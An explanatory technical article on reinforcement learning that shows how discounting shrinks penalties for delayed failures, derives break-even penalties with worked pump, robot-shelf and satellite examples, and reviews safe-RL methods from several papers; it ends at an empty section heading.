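# Discounting, delayed catastrophes and the short-sightedness of densely shaped rewards

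## How a late failure loses its weight

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The designer writes a rule that awards points, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that it collects more of them. Most training procedures count later points for less than immediate ones. This causes trouble when an action leads to disaster only after a long delay, because the procedure shrinks the penalty, sometimes to almost nothing, before comparing that action with a safer one.

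Time in such a problem runs in steps. At each step the agent is in a *state*, a description of its situation, such as the position of a vehicle or the condition of a patient. It takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and passes to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance. A penalty is simply a negative reward. The rule that assigns actions to states is the agent's *policy*, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards weighted by their delay:

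G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1.0 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so discounting favours reaching it quickly. The same arithmetic favours delaying penalties, and a disaster delayed long enough barely reduces the agent's discounted return.

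### Horizon and half-life

The value of γ is hard to interpret on its own, so practitioners convert it into a number of steps. The *discount horizon* is 1/(1−γ), which is also the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …. For γ close to 1, about 63% of the total weight falls within the horizon and the other 37% after it, so later rewards still count. The *half-life*, ln 2 / −ln γ, is the delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon and explains it as proportional to the half-life, which is about 0.69 times the horizon when γ is near 1.

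| γ | Discount horizon | Half-life | Weight left after 100 steps | Horizon at 50 steps a second | Horizon at 10 steps a second | Horizon at one step a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 steps | 0.003% | 0.2 s | 1 s | 10 min |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 37% | 2 s | 10 s | 1 h 40 min |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 90% | 20 s | 100 s | 16 h 40 min |

Moving γ from 0.99 to 0.999 looks like a rounding adjustment and makes the horizon ten times longer.

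The last three columns matter to anyone who reuses a discount setting from another project. The discount applies once per step, however long the step is, so the horizon in seconds is the step length divided by (1−γ). Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, point out that an agent with a constant γ becomes more short-sighted as its steps get shorter. If an engineer upgrades a controller from 10 decisions a second to 50 and leaves γ at 0.99, the horizon falls from ten seconds to two. They correct for this by raising γ to the power of the step length. Here the new step is one fifth as long as the old one, so γ becomes 0.99 to the power of one fifth, or about 0.998, which restores the ten-second horizon.

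In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) instead chose a physical time horizon and calculated γ from it. They trained controllers for a simulated engine in which detonation waves circle a ring-shaped chamber. They set γ = 1 − Δt/T, where Δt is the step length and T is the length of time the controller should take into account. With T fixed at 10 time units, steps of 0.25 to 8 units give values of γ from 0.975 down to 0.2. They report better training this way than with one γ for every step length. Readers need the step length as well as γ to work out how many seconds ahead the agent's return reaches.

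Long horizons are possible but require more computing. OpenAI (2018) trained a team of five neural networks to play Dota 2, a video game whose matches last 45 minutes on average. The system acted on every fourth frame at 30 frames a second, and during training OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. According to OpenAI, the longest half-life in the paper that introduced its training algorithm was half a second. Yet an average match runs to about 20,000 moves, and 0.9997 to the power of 20,000 is roughly 0.0025, so at the first move a victory at the end of the match was still discounted to about a quarter of one per cent of its value.

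### Why designers discount at all

Without a discount, the return of a process that never ends can be infinite. If two policies both have infinite returns, we can't rank them by return. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor γ below 1 caps the return at 1/(1−γ).

Discounting also makes learning converge. Many algorithms estimate the return that follows each action in each state, and improve the estimates in repeated sweeps. Each sweep replaces every estimate with the immediate reward plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. This multiplies any error in the next state's estimate by γ, so the largest error shrinks by at least that factor each time. Chen and colleagues show that after k sweeps, at most γᵏ of the original error remains. Reducing it to 1% takes at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, about 460 at 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999. Those figures assume exact knowledge of how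 the environment behaves. Holme and colleagues describe a further difficulty for agents that learn from experience. The longer the horizon, the more actions could deserve the credit or blame for each outcome. A designer who lowers γ to get training to work therefore has a sound engineering reason, but one unrelated to how much a late failure matters.

Shrinking late penalties would be correct under one reading of γ, in which the whole process has a constant chance of 1−γ of ending at each step. A reward 100 steps away should then count for γ¹⁰⁰ of its value, since that is the probability that the process lasts long enough for the agent to receive it. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) set out this derivation in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, and they call it a strong assumption that the chance of ending is known and constant. *Examining average and discounted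 reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) adds a condition that bears directly on safety, which is that the ending must be independent of what the agent does. The reading may be inaccurate when the ending depends on the agent's states or actions.

Whether a delayed catastrophe happens depends on the agent's actions. If a designer picks γ = 0.99 because it keeps training stable, the return discounts a late failure as if the plant had a 1% chance at each step of shutting down harmlessly, for outside reasons, before the failure happened. Unless the plant really has that chance of shutting down, nothing about the problem justifies the discount.

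If a task has a fixed, known length, the sum of rewards is finite even without discounting, so γ can be 1. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recommends the fixed-length formulation partly because it avoids what the paper calls discounting bias, the systematic preference for short-term over long-term rewards. This formulation helps only with failures that occur before the task ends, since a failure even one step later has no weight.

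### Failures and the point of no return

The delay that matters for discounting is the time between the mistake and the failure, and the mistake often has no immediate visible effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates this with an agent driving a car towards a pedestrian. In one version, the car has room to slow down. In the other, it has not hit the pedestrian yet, but it is too close and moving too fast to avoid doing so, even if the agent brakes immediately.

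The collision is a *failure state*. In an *irrecoverable state*, no failure has occurred yet, but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. The car is in such a state just before the collision, when it is still moving but can no longer stop in time. Other authors call these states dead ends or unviable states. Thomas and colleagues assume that the engineer can list the failure states, such as a robot lying on the ground or a car on the wrong side of the road. They do not assume that the engineer can list the irrecoverable states, which would require knowing how the system moves, such as the car's braking distance at every speed. So a designer usually attaches the *failure penalty* to the crash, some steps after the last decision that could have prevented it.

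The number of steps between entering an irrecoverable state and the failure itself is the *time to failure*. For the car, it cannot exceed the time needed to brake to a standstill. Thomas and colleagues' method assumes that the time to failure has a fairly small upper bound. In their experiments, mostly with simulated robots that can fall over, they looked 10 steps ahead with γ = 0.99, which leaves a penalty 10 steps away at 90% of its size. Discounting barely shrinks the penalty for failures that happen this quickly, so success in these experiments is weak evidence about slower failures.

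*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes the same boundary by defining the safe states. These form the *viability kernel*, the set of all states from which some course of action avoids failure for ever. From any state outside it, the system fails within a finite time. The paper also shows that a penalty of size P for a failure t steps from now subtracts γᵗP from the return, while a policy that never fails loses nothing.

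Viability is a weaker condition than being able to return to earlier states. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) shows this with a toy spaceship that has states numbered 1 to 5, where 5 is the crash. States 1, 2 and 3 form the viability kernel, the set of states from which the ship can avoid crashing forever. State 3 belongs to the kernel even though the ship can never return from it to 1 or 2. In state 4 the ship has not yet crashed, but it can no longer avoid crashing.

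When outcomes are random, a definition of viability must specify how likely avoiding failure has to be. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) counts a state as viable only if some policy avoids failure at all times with probability one. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only a high probability of staying safe over a chosen number of steps. This weaker definition can reintroduce short-sightedness. If the chosen number is 100, a state that is certain to lead to failure after 500 steps counts as viable.

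### Dense rewards

A *dense* reward arrives at most or all steps, while a *sparse* one arrives rarely, such as only when the agent reaches its goal. Murphy contrasts a reward of 1 for reaching the goal with a score at every step for how closely the current state resembles it. Designers prefer dense rewards because an untrained agent acts more or less at random. If it never reaches the goal, every attempt earns zero under a sparse reward, and the training procedure has no basis for favouring one attempt over another.

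The gain from a dense reward can be large. OpenAI's reward for Dota consisted mostly of running statistics that human players also watch, such as wealth, kills and deaths. When OpenAI based the reward only on winning or losing in an earlier one-against-one version of the system, training was about ten times slower and reached 70 on a skill scale, compared with 90 for the best version trained with the dense reward. Holme and colleagues likewise found that signals based mainly on eventual success carried too little information to train their engine controllers.

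Writers also call such a reward *shaped* when the designer has added it to guide learning. One form, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions. Hand-made rewards in general have no such guarantee, and the agent receives credit for whatever they measure at the time they measure it. Some early policies in the engine study produced wave patterns that looked regular at the end of each action but were irregular in between, because the reward used at that stage took too little account of what happened during the action. Holme and colleagues fixed this by scoring stability over the whole action.

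When a hazard is slow, a dense reward starts arriving at once, at full or nearly full weight. The penalty for the failure is weighted by γ raised to the power of the time to failure.

### A pump that breaks down late

The calculations from here on use a simple example. A controller runs a pump and chooses between fast and slow at every step. A dense reward for the amount pumped gives 1.0 for a fast step and 0.8 for a slow one. Running slow never harms the pump, but even one fast step makes a breakdown certain N steps later, whatever the controller does in the meantime. The breakdown brings a penalty P, and the pump earns nothing afterwards.

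The broken pump is the failure state. A pump that has run fast but still works is in an irrecoverable state, and its time to failure is N steps from the first fast choice. The viability kernel contains only the pump that has never run fast. Real pumps wear gradually and break at times no one can predict exactly, but the example leaves this out to keep to a single delay and a single penalty.

Take N = 500 and γ = 0.99, the discount factor that Thomas and colleagues used for their robots. At the moment when the controller chooses fast, the breakdown enters the return as

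0.99⁵⁰⁰ × P ≈ 0.0066 × P.

Discounting leaves 0.66% of the penalty. A penalty of 1,000 therefore counts as a loss of 6.6 when the controller chooses, while the extra 0.2 for the first fast step counts in full. Whether a loss of 6.6 makes the slow course better depends on everything else the two courses earn. The *break-even penalty* is the value of P at which the two courses tie.

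## Calculating a penalty large enough for a delayed failure

### The pump's break-even penalty

Write f for the reward of a fast step and s for the reward of a slow one. A controller that always runs slow collects s at every step for ever, so its return is

s/(1−γ).

A controller that has run fast once gains nothing by slowing down afterwards, so it runs fast for all N steps and then takes the penalty P. Its return is

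f(1−γᴺ)/(1−γ) − γᴺP.

Setting the two returns equal gives the break-even penalty P*:

P* = ((f−s)/γᴺ − f)/(1−γ).

Letting the controller run slow for a while and switch to fast later does not change the answer, because a pump that has never run fast is in the same state at every step. If slow is the better choice now, it is also the better choice at every later step.

With f = 1, s = 0.8, γ = 0.99 and N = 500, the slow course is worth 80 and the fast course is worth 99.3 before the penalty. The discounted penalty has to offset the difference of 19.3. Discounting reduces the penalty to 0.66% of its original size, so P* is 2,944. With a penalty of 1,000, the controller still runs the pump until it breaks.

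| Steps to breakdown (N) | Share of the penalty left at the decision | Fast return before the penalty | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 63.4 | none needed |
| 160 | 20% | 79.97 | none needed |
| 200 | 13% | 86.6 | 49 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 99.3 | 2,944 |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% | 100.0 | 463,000 |

Up to N = 160, the pump needs no penalty, because a broken pump earns nothing and 0.8 at every future step is worth more than 160 fast steps followed by no reward. Designers often rely on this deterrent by ending the episode, one run of the task, when the failure happens. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes it as a comparison method on two driving tasks, where a simulated car lost all later reward if it crossed a wall or, in one task, hit a pillar. The car crashed less often as training went on, but of the four methods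 tested, this one still caused the most violations on one task and the second most on the other.

For long delays the −f hardly matters, and P* is close to (f−s)/((1−γ)γᴺ). It grows in proportion to f−s, the extra reward for running fast, and doubles with every further half-life of delay, which is 69 steps at γ = 0.99. A mistake about the delay therefore matters far more than a mistake about the rewards. If the designer has underestimated the extra reward by half, doubling the penalty roughly corrects it. Doubling the penalty for a 500-step delay makes it large enough only for delays of up to 567 steps, and multiplying it by ten raises that limit to 726. A designer who can't tell whether the breakdown takes 500 steps or 1,000 needs a penalty 157 times the one for 500 steps to be safe in both cases.

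Someone checking existing settings can solve the same equation for N, which gives the longest delay that a given penalty covers:

N = ln((P(1−γ) + f)/(f−s)) / (−ln γ).

A penalty of 1,000 at γ = 0.99 deters the controller from breakdowns up to 398 steps away. Anything slower is profitable.

### A bound from the range of rewards

Most systems offer more than two courses of action, and nobody can write down the return of each. Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient penalty from much less: the highest and lowest rewards, the discount factor, and a number H* of steps within which failure must follow an unsafe action. They change the problem so that a failed system stays failed and receives −C at every step for ever. Every unsafe action then has a lower return than every safe one, provided that

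C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

The proof sets the best possible result of an unsafe action against the worst possible result of a safe one. After an unsafe action the agent can earn at most r_max for H* steps, and then it receives −C for ever. That adds up to at most

(r_max(1−γ^H*) − Cγ^H*)/(1−γ).

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever, earning at least r_min at every step, so its return is at least r_min/(1−γ). Requiring the first expression to be smaller than the second, multiplying both by 1−γ and solving for C gives the bound. The proof counts H* from the unsafe action, so a designer who measures the delay from the irrecoverable state that follows should add one step.

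A penalty of C at every step after the failure is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1−γ) at the moment of failure. For the pump at N = 500, the bound gives C = 29.4 and a single penalty 100 times as large, 2,944, which is exactly the break-even penalty. The bound is tight here because the pump meets both extremes in the proof: running fast earns the highest reward at every step until the breakdown, and running slow earns the lowest reward forever. If the program ends the episode at failure, the designer has to enter the single penalty, because C alone is only 1% of the necessary amount.

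Outside such extreme cases, the bound can be far larger than the penalty the agent needs. Suppose the pump also has an off switch, and a step with the pump off earns zero reward. No sensible controller would turn the pump off, so the true break-even penalty remains 2,944. But r_min falls from 0.8 to 0, which raises the bound to about 15,100.

### Testing the bound on simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues built their formula into a training method called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). In a *model-based* method, the agent learns to predict how its environment responds and practises partly on those predictions, so it can encounter some failures in simulation before they happen in reality.

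After each episode, SMBPO refits a group of neural networks that predict the next state and reward. It recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards recorded so far. It then picks states the agent has actually visited and simulates a short run, or *rollout*, from each. The agent trains on a mixture of about 10% real steps and 90% simulated ones. When a step ends in a failure state, SMBPO sets the value of that state to −C/(1−γ).

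Ideally the rollouts are longer than H*, but the designer doesn't know H*. Longer rollouts are also less accurate, because each prediction starts from the errors of the one before. Thomas and colleagues tried 5 and 10 steps, found 10 slightly better and used it throughout.

They also prove a guarantee for agents with imperfect predictions. It requires a model that returns a set of possible next states, always including the true one, and an agent that assumes the worst of them. In the experiments they averaged over the networks' predictions instead, so the guarantee does not cover the version they tested. Averaging worked better, probably because assuming the worst made the agent too cautious to explore.

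The tests used four simulated robots (a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid) that earn reward for moving forward. Failure meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The usual reward for three of these tasks includes a constant bonus for every step the robot stays up. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus because it also discourages falling, and its effect would have been mixed with that of the penalty.

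SMBPO matched or exceeded the returns of four methods that learn without a predictive model, with a fraction of their safety violations. Part of that advantage may come from the predictive model itself, so a better test of the penalty is the comparison with MBPO, which is the same algorithm with C set to zero. MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but caused more violations. Fixing C by hand at larger values made the robots fail less often but take longer to learn to move.

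The formula gives a small lump-sum penalty when failure comes quickly, as in a fall. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a delay of 10 steps, the penalty is about 10.6. With a delay of 500 steps, it is about 15,100, more than 1,400 times as large. The experiments do not show whether an agent can learn from a penalty of that size.

### Using the value of the safe course

A more exact formula replaces the lowest single reward with what a good safe policy would actually earn. Massiani and colleagues prove, as Theorem 2 of *Safe Value Functions*, that for a system without randomness and with bounded rewards a sufficient penalty is

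P* = [R_U(1−γ^(T+1))/(1−γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_low] / γ^T.

T is the longest possible time to failure from any irrecoverable state, and R_U is the highest reward available in such states. V_low is the lowest return the best safe policy earns from any state in the viability kernel. The middle term compares two immediate rewards, R_out and R_in. R_out is the highest reward for any action that leaves the kernel or happens outside it, and R_in is the lowest reward for any action that stays inside.

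For the original pump, this gives a penalty of 2,945, one more than the exact break-even penalty, because the theorem also allows for a reward at the step of failure. Because V_low is still the 80 that a pump earns by running slow, the off switch raises the penalty only to about 3,070, compared with the 15,100 that Thomas and colleagues' bound requires.

With any penalty above P*, every optimal policy is safe and earns as much as any safe policy can, so in theory an excessive penalty does no harm. But the inputs to P* are hard to know. Finding V_low requires solving the same problem the agent is supposed to learn, and Massiani and colleagues had to compute it by brute force on a grid even for a simple simulated satellite.

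In the fully worked example, a robot stands on a shelf of length L and can drive at speed v. It loses nothing while resting at the far end, but loses 1 per unit of time everywhere else on the shelf. If it drives over the ledge, it gains 1 per unit of time as it falls, then hits the floor and breaks after a time T_f. The reward is deliberately perverse, so a robot at the ledge has to choose between losing reward on the drive to safety and gaining reward during a fall that breaks it.

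Time in this example is continuous, and the discount after a time t is e^(−t/τ). The constant τ corresponds to the discount horizon, measured in units of time. Driving to the far end takes L/v and costs τ(1 − e^(−L/(vτ))). Falling earns τ(1 − e^(−T_f/τ)) and then brings the penalty, which the discount multiplies by e^(−T_f/τ). The two choices break even at

P* = τ(2 − e^(−L/(vτ)))e^(T_f/τ) − τ.

The factor e^(T_f/τ) plays the same role as 1/γᴺ for the pump. Both depend on the time to failure as a multiple of the horizon. With L = 1, v = 0.2 and τ = 1, the robot needs a penalty of 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit of time, about 295 if it lasts 5 and about 43,900 if it lasts 10.

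Changing the horizon instead, with the fall fixed at 1 unit of time, produces a less obvious pattern.

| Horizon τ | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,405 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 5.9 |

The required penalty is enormous when the horizon is very short, because the floor is ten horizons away. It is lowest near τ = 1.5, then climbs towards 6 as the horizon lengthens. With a long horizon, the robot takes full account of the penalty, but also of the 5 units of time it would spend driving at a reward of −1 per unit, and of the 1 it would gain by falling. Massiani and colleagues warn that a longer horizon can therefore encourage failure when safe states carry negative rewards.

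This effect is small on the shelf because the robot's costs stop at the far end, but in other tasks costs can continue indefinitely. Suppose a designer scores the pump by its running costs, with −0.8 for a fast step, −1.0 for a slow one and nothing once it has broken. A breakdown then ends the costs. For a breakdown after 500 steps, the formula gives a required penalty of about 3,120 at γ = 0.99 and 1,130 at γ = 0.999, but 10,100 at γ = 0.9999. Raising γ without recalculating the penalty could make a safe setting dangerous.

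### Letting the agent estimate the penalty

Another formula avoids the exponential growth by leaving out the discount. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, consider tasks that always end, either in a safe goal or in an unsafe state, and in which the agent maximises the plain sum of its rewards. They ask how large a penalty has to be to make the agent minimise its chance of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are. Their *Minmax penalty* has the size

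(r_max − r_min) × diameter / controllability,

or the size of the worst ordinary reward if that is more severe. The *diameter* is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. *Controllability* measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, take the state from which their chances of a safe ending differ most. The smallest such difference over all pairs is the controllability. It is 1 when actions have certain results and approaches 0 as chance takes over.

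The penalty needed to keep an agent out of an unsafe state depends on the length of the task. In a small example, an agent loses 1 point of reward per step and can walk to a goal or to a closer unsafe state. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is only 1, the agent goes there to stop losing reward. It takes the longer route to the goal only if the penalty is above 2.

The Minmax penalty is 1,000 when rewards are between 0 and 1, each action has a certain result and the diameter is 1,000 steps. Thomas and colleagues' bound requires a penalty of about 2.3 million when the discount is 0.99 and the failure delay is 1,000 steps. The two formulas apply to different kinds of task, but the comparison indicates how much of the larger penalty is needed only to cancel the discount.

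The 2023 paper presents the Minmax penalty as the exact threshold. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), a later poster on the same work, makes the weaker claim that diameter and controllability only give bounds on the threshold. It adds that estimating the threshold accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does this efficiently in general.

Their practical algorithm therefore uses a rough estimate. As it learns, the agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, and the difference is the penalty for entering an unsafe state. They tested this in a small grid with a pool of lava, where the agent's moves sometimes went astray. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, the small ones produced unsafe policies and the large ones slowed learning, while the estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. The estimated penalty also settled at a higher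 value when the agent's moves were less reliable.

In a harder navigation task with obstacles, three standard methods earned high returns by taking short, risky routes. The agent with the estimated penalty collided far less often but earned somewhat lower returns. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues keep the same rule in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (2026) and stress that it adds no settings for the designer to tune.

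These tests would not reveal the rule's weakness with slow failures, because collisions follow quickly from the actions that cause them. If the pump's controller estimated its values with γ = 0.99, the highest estimate would be about 99 and the lowest, before any penalty, would be at least 0. The rule would therefore start with a penalty of at most 99, but the pump needs a penalty of 2,944. Each breakdown would lower the lowest estimate and raise the next penalty, so the controller would have to destroy many pumps before the penalty was large enough.

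### Delays with no known limit

Thomas et al. and Massiani et al. both assume an upper limit on the time to failure. Many systems have no such limit, at least in a smooth mathematical model. For example, suppose a robot is leaning slightly too far for its motors to pull it upright. The closer it is to the angle from which it could still recover, the longer it takes to fall, and this time can be arbitrarily long. No finite penalty is then large enough for every irrecoverable state.

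Massiani and colleagues answer that such models are often accurate enough for control, but that people do not see the extreme delays they predict in real systems. They suggest using a model with abrupt changes near the boundary, so that a limit exists. This is reasonable for a falling robot but helps less with corrosion or slow contamination, where very long delays do occur.

The agent's behaviour can also lengthen the delay. T is the *longest* time to failure under any sequence of actions, so if a pump that is bound to fail could last 500 steps at full speed and 1,000 with careful handling, the designer has to use 1,000. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to postpone the breakdown. Massiani and colleagues conclude that a designer who can identify an earlier stage of the same failure should penalise that stage instead.

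If the delay varies purely by chance, a smaller penalty is enough than for a fixed delay with the same average, because the return contains the average of γᴺ over the possible delays. Suppose the pump breaks after 200 or 800 steps with equal probability, and the controller can neither predict nor influence which. The average delay is 500 steps, but the early breakdowns are discounted much less, so the break-even penalty falls from 2,944 to about 198. Using the average delay in the formula therefore gives a larger penalty than necessary. This penalty is no longer safe if the controller can tell in advance which pumps will last longer, because it can then run only those pumps fast.

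### When chance enters

Randomness about *whether* the failure happens, by contrast, raises the penalty needed. If running fast causes only one pump in ten to eventually fail and does the others no harm, a large enough penalty still exists, but for a 500-step delay it has to be about 30,300, roughly ten times the original figure.

A large enough penalty may not exist if the safe course carries a risk of its own. For example, suppose a pump is running fast and will certainly break in 500 steps unless the controller closes a valve. Closing the valve has a 1% chance of breaking the pump immediately, and otherwise lets it run slowly for ever. After discounting, the expected penalty is 0.01P for closing the valve and 0.0066P for doing nothing, so the controller does nothing. Raising P scales both penalties equally, so no value of P makes the controller close the valve.

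Thomas and colleagues run into this obstacle when they extend their bound to random systems. Let p be the failure probability below which an action counts as safe, and let q be the lowest probability that a dangerous action leads to failure within H steps. Their formula gives a finite C only if qγᴴ is greater than p. Even if the dangerous action always ends in failure, a delay of 500 steps at γ = 0.99 means p must be below 0.66%. They also remark that q can't exceed p, which would make the condition impossible to meet, but it can hold if safe actions hardly ever fail and dangerous ones usually do. They did no experiments with random systems.

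The agent's own choices can also be random. Soft actor-critic, the widely used algorithm on which SMBPO builds, adds a bonus for varied behaviour, and a setting called the *temperature* controls the size of the bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* shows that with this bonus no finite penalty produces a perfectly safe policy, because the agent keeps a small probability of choosing every action. A larger penalty can only reduce the probability of each unsafe action below some small number δ. Raising the temperature counteracts the penalty, and on a grid with a cliff, any fixed penalty became too small once the temperature was high enough.

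Even a small δ is too large for a hazard like the pump's, where one fast step is fatal. A controller that chooses fast with a probability of 1% at each step has only a 0.66% chance of avoiding it for 500 steps. A simple remedy for the finished agent is to make it always take its most probable action, which is perfectly safe if the penalty is above some finite threshold. This doesn't prevent failures during training, when the agent still acts at random.

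### Penalties too large to learn from

The theorems assume an agent that computes its returns exactly, but in practice a neural network estimates them. Massiani and colleagues say that very large penalties make the numerical problem badly conditioned, so that small errors have large consequences, and cause the agent to explore poorly. They regard it as an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety once a network represents the values.

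In the pump example, the penalty for a breakdown after 1,000 steps is 463,000. The same network has to produce values near −463,000 just before the breakdown and distinguish 80 from 100 at the decision. An error of 0.01% of the largest value is 46, more than twice the difference of 20 that determines the choice.

In theory only a penalty that is too small does harm, but in practice an excessive one does as well. Massiani and colleagues recommend the smallest sufficient penalty and point to methods from classical optimisation that start with a moderate penalty and adjust it step by step. When the delay before a failure is short, the range of workable penalties is usually wide. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents trained with plain penalties respected their safety limits and did better than a specialised algorithm. As the delay grows, the smallest sufficient penalty rises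 exponentially and the workable range disappears. The designer then gains more from shortening the delay or weakening the discount than from raising the penalty further.

### Tasks that accept some risk

A large penalty can steer the agent towards safety only if a safe course exists. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models under a limit on worst-case cost, states this condition explicitly. As the penalty grows towards infinity, the best policy almost surely avoids the penalty, provided that at least one policy can satisfy the limit with a finite return. If none can, every policy becomes infinitely bad, and the penalty no longer distinguishes between them. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to do harm in systems where disturbances make some failures unavoidable, and suggest that the designer should then set an acceptable level of risk.

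Penalties are poorly suited to that aim too. Massiani and colleagues show why with an example that has two states and γ = 0.1. The agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or take an action that earns a reward and leads to failure. Let θ be the probability that it takes the second action. The designer allows a discounted risk of 0.01, and since the discounted risk is 0.1θ, the best permitted policy has θ = 0.1. With a penalty P, the agent's return is

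0.1θ(1 − 0.1P).

The agent always chooses failure if P is below 10, because the return rises with θ, and never does if P is above 10. At exactly 10, the return is zero for every θ, so the agent has no reason to choose the designer's intended 10% over 0% or 100%.

General theory guarantees that for a suitable penalty, the policy with θ = 0.1 is *among* the best. P = 10 is such a penalty, but training may return any of the other best policies instead. The problem disappears when the permitted risk is zero, because the designer then wants one of the extremes.

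One way to keep using penalties is to include the cost accumulated so far in the agent's state. Jiang, Mai and colleagues do this, and penalise only runs whose total cost exceeds the limit. The agent can then behave differently when it is close to the limit, which a fixed penalty for each failure doesn't make possible.

Oh and colleagues reject risk allowances for catastrophic failures because a limit on the *expected* cost still permits a rare disaster in a single run. Their safety filter sits between the agent and its environment and replaces any action that would leave the viability kernel. One version simulates each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allows the action only if the car can still reach a known safe state. With this filter they recorded no violations in five training runs on each of the two driving tasks, and the final returns matched or exceeded those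 of the unfiltered methods. Discounting can't weaken the filter, because it doesn't use a penalty, but the filter has to detect irrecoverable states in time. This is easy for a car that is safe whenever it has stopped and much harder for a pump whose damage takes 500 steps to appear.

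## Checking what a shaped reward does to the required penalty

A designer who adds a term to the reward has to recalculate the break-even penalty. Some terms lower it or leave it unchanged, but others raise it so far that a previously sufficient penalty no longer keeps the agent safe. The designer mainly needs to find out whether the agent can still collect a positive reward, or avoid a negative one, once failure has become unavoidable.

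### Which terms raise the penalty

A failure penalty works when every course that leaves the viability kernel is worth less than staying inside it. Massiani and colleagues sort shaping terms by their effect on that comparison. Positive rewards for safe states and costs in irrecoverable states never raise the required penalty, and they can lower it. Positive rewards in irrecoverable states raise it because they increase what the agent earns on the way to failure. Costs inside the kernel also raise it because they reduce the return of the safe course. In the formula from their Theorem 2, the increased earnings before failure enter through R_U and R_out, and the reduced safe return enters through V_low and R_in.

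Their simulated satellite shows the size of these effects. Its state is its distance from a planet and its speed towards or away from the planet, and a thruster pushes it inwards or outwards. Its task is to settle at a distance of 10. It fails if it crashes, which happens at a distance of 1, or loses radio contact, which happens at 15. Each step lasts one second and γ is 0.6, so the discount horizon is only 2.5 steps.

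If the satellite earns 1 at its resting point and nothing elsewhere, any positive penalty is enough, because a satellite that can no longer avoid failure can't reach the resting point and so earns nothing before it fails. Massiani and colleagues then tried a denser reward, which gives 1 whenever the distance is between 9 and 11, whatever the speed. A satellite that crosses this band too fast to stop still receives the reward, and the required penalty rises to 111. At γ = 0.6, even receiving this reward at every step forever is worth only 2.5, so most of the 111 offsets the discounting of a failure several steps later.

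Another dense reward only subtracts. At every step it subtracts the square of the thrust, plus 1 if the speed is 2 or more. A satellite that is moving fast but can still brake in time loses reward for both its speed and its braking. Failure ends these deductions, and the required penalty is 136. Under both dense rewards, the agent still values the resting point most. A designer who only checks that the agent prefers the goal would not notice that, when the penalty is too small, the agent also prefers some doomed states to some safe ones.

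Designers who don't know the exact boundary of the kernel can still check, for each term in the reward, whether a doomed system could gain from it and whether a safe system would have to be penalized by it.

### Bonuses and costs on the pump

The pump's break-even formula, P* = ((f−s)/γᴺ − f)/(1−γ), shows how the required penalty changes when any term alters the reward for a fast step (f) or a slow one (s). The table uses γ = 0.99.

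| Change to the pump's reward | f | s | Penalty at N = 100 | Penalty at N = 200 | Penalty at N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.8 | none needed | 49 | 2,944 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for running fast | 1.5 | 0.8 | 41 | 372 | 10,504 |
| Bonus of 0.1 for running slow | 1.0 | 0.9 | none needed | none needed | 1,422 |
| Bonus of 1 while the pump works | 2.0 | 1.8 | none needed | none needed | 2,844 |
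| Cost of 1 while the pump works | 0.0 | −0.2 | 55 | 149 | 3,044 |

The bonus for running fast is a typical throughput incentive, and the controller keeps collecting it after the first fast step has made a breakdown inevitable. For a breakdown after 200 steps, the bonus raises the break-even penalty from 49 to about 372. For a breakdown after 100 steps, the original pump needed no penalty, but with the bonus it needs a penalty of about 41. If a designer sets the penalty to 1,000 and then adds the bonus, the longest delay for which the penalty is large enough falls from 398 steps to 278.

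A bonus for running slow has the opposite effect because it rewards only safe behaviour. As little as 0.1 per step halves the penalty required for a 500-step delay.

The pump earns a bonus whenever it works, whether its state is safe or irrecoverable, so the bonus fits neither class. On balance it lowers the required penalty, because a safe pump collects it for longer. The reduction is 100 at every delay, which removes the need for a penalty at a delay of 200 steps but makes little difference at 500.

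### Step costs that reward early failure

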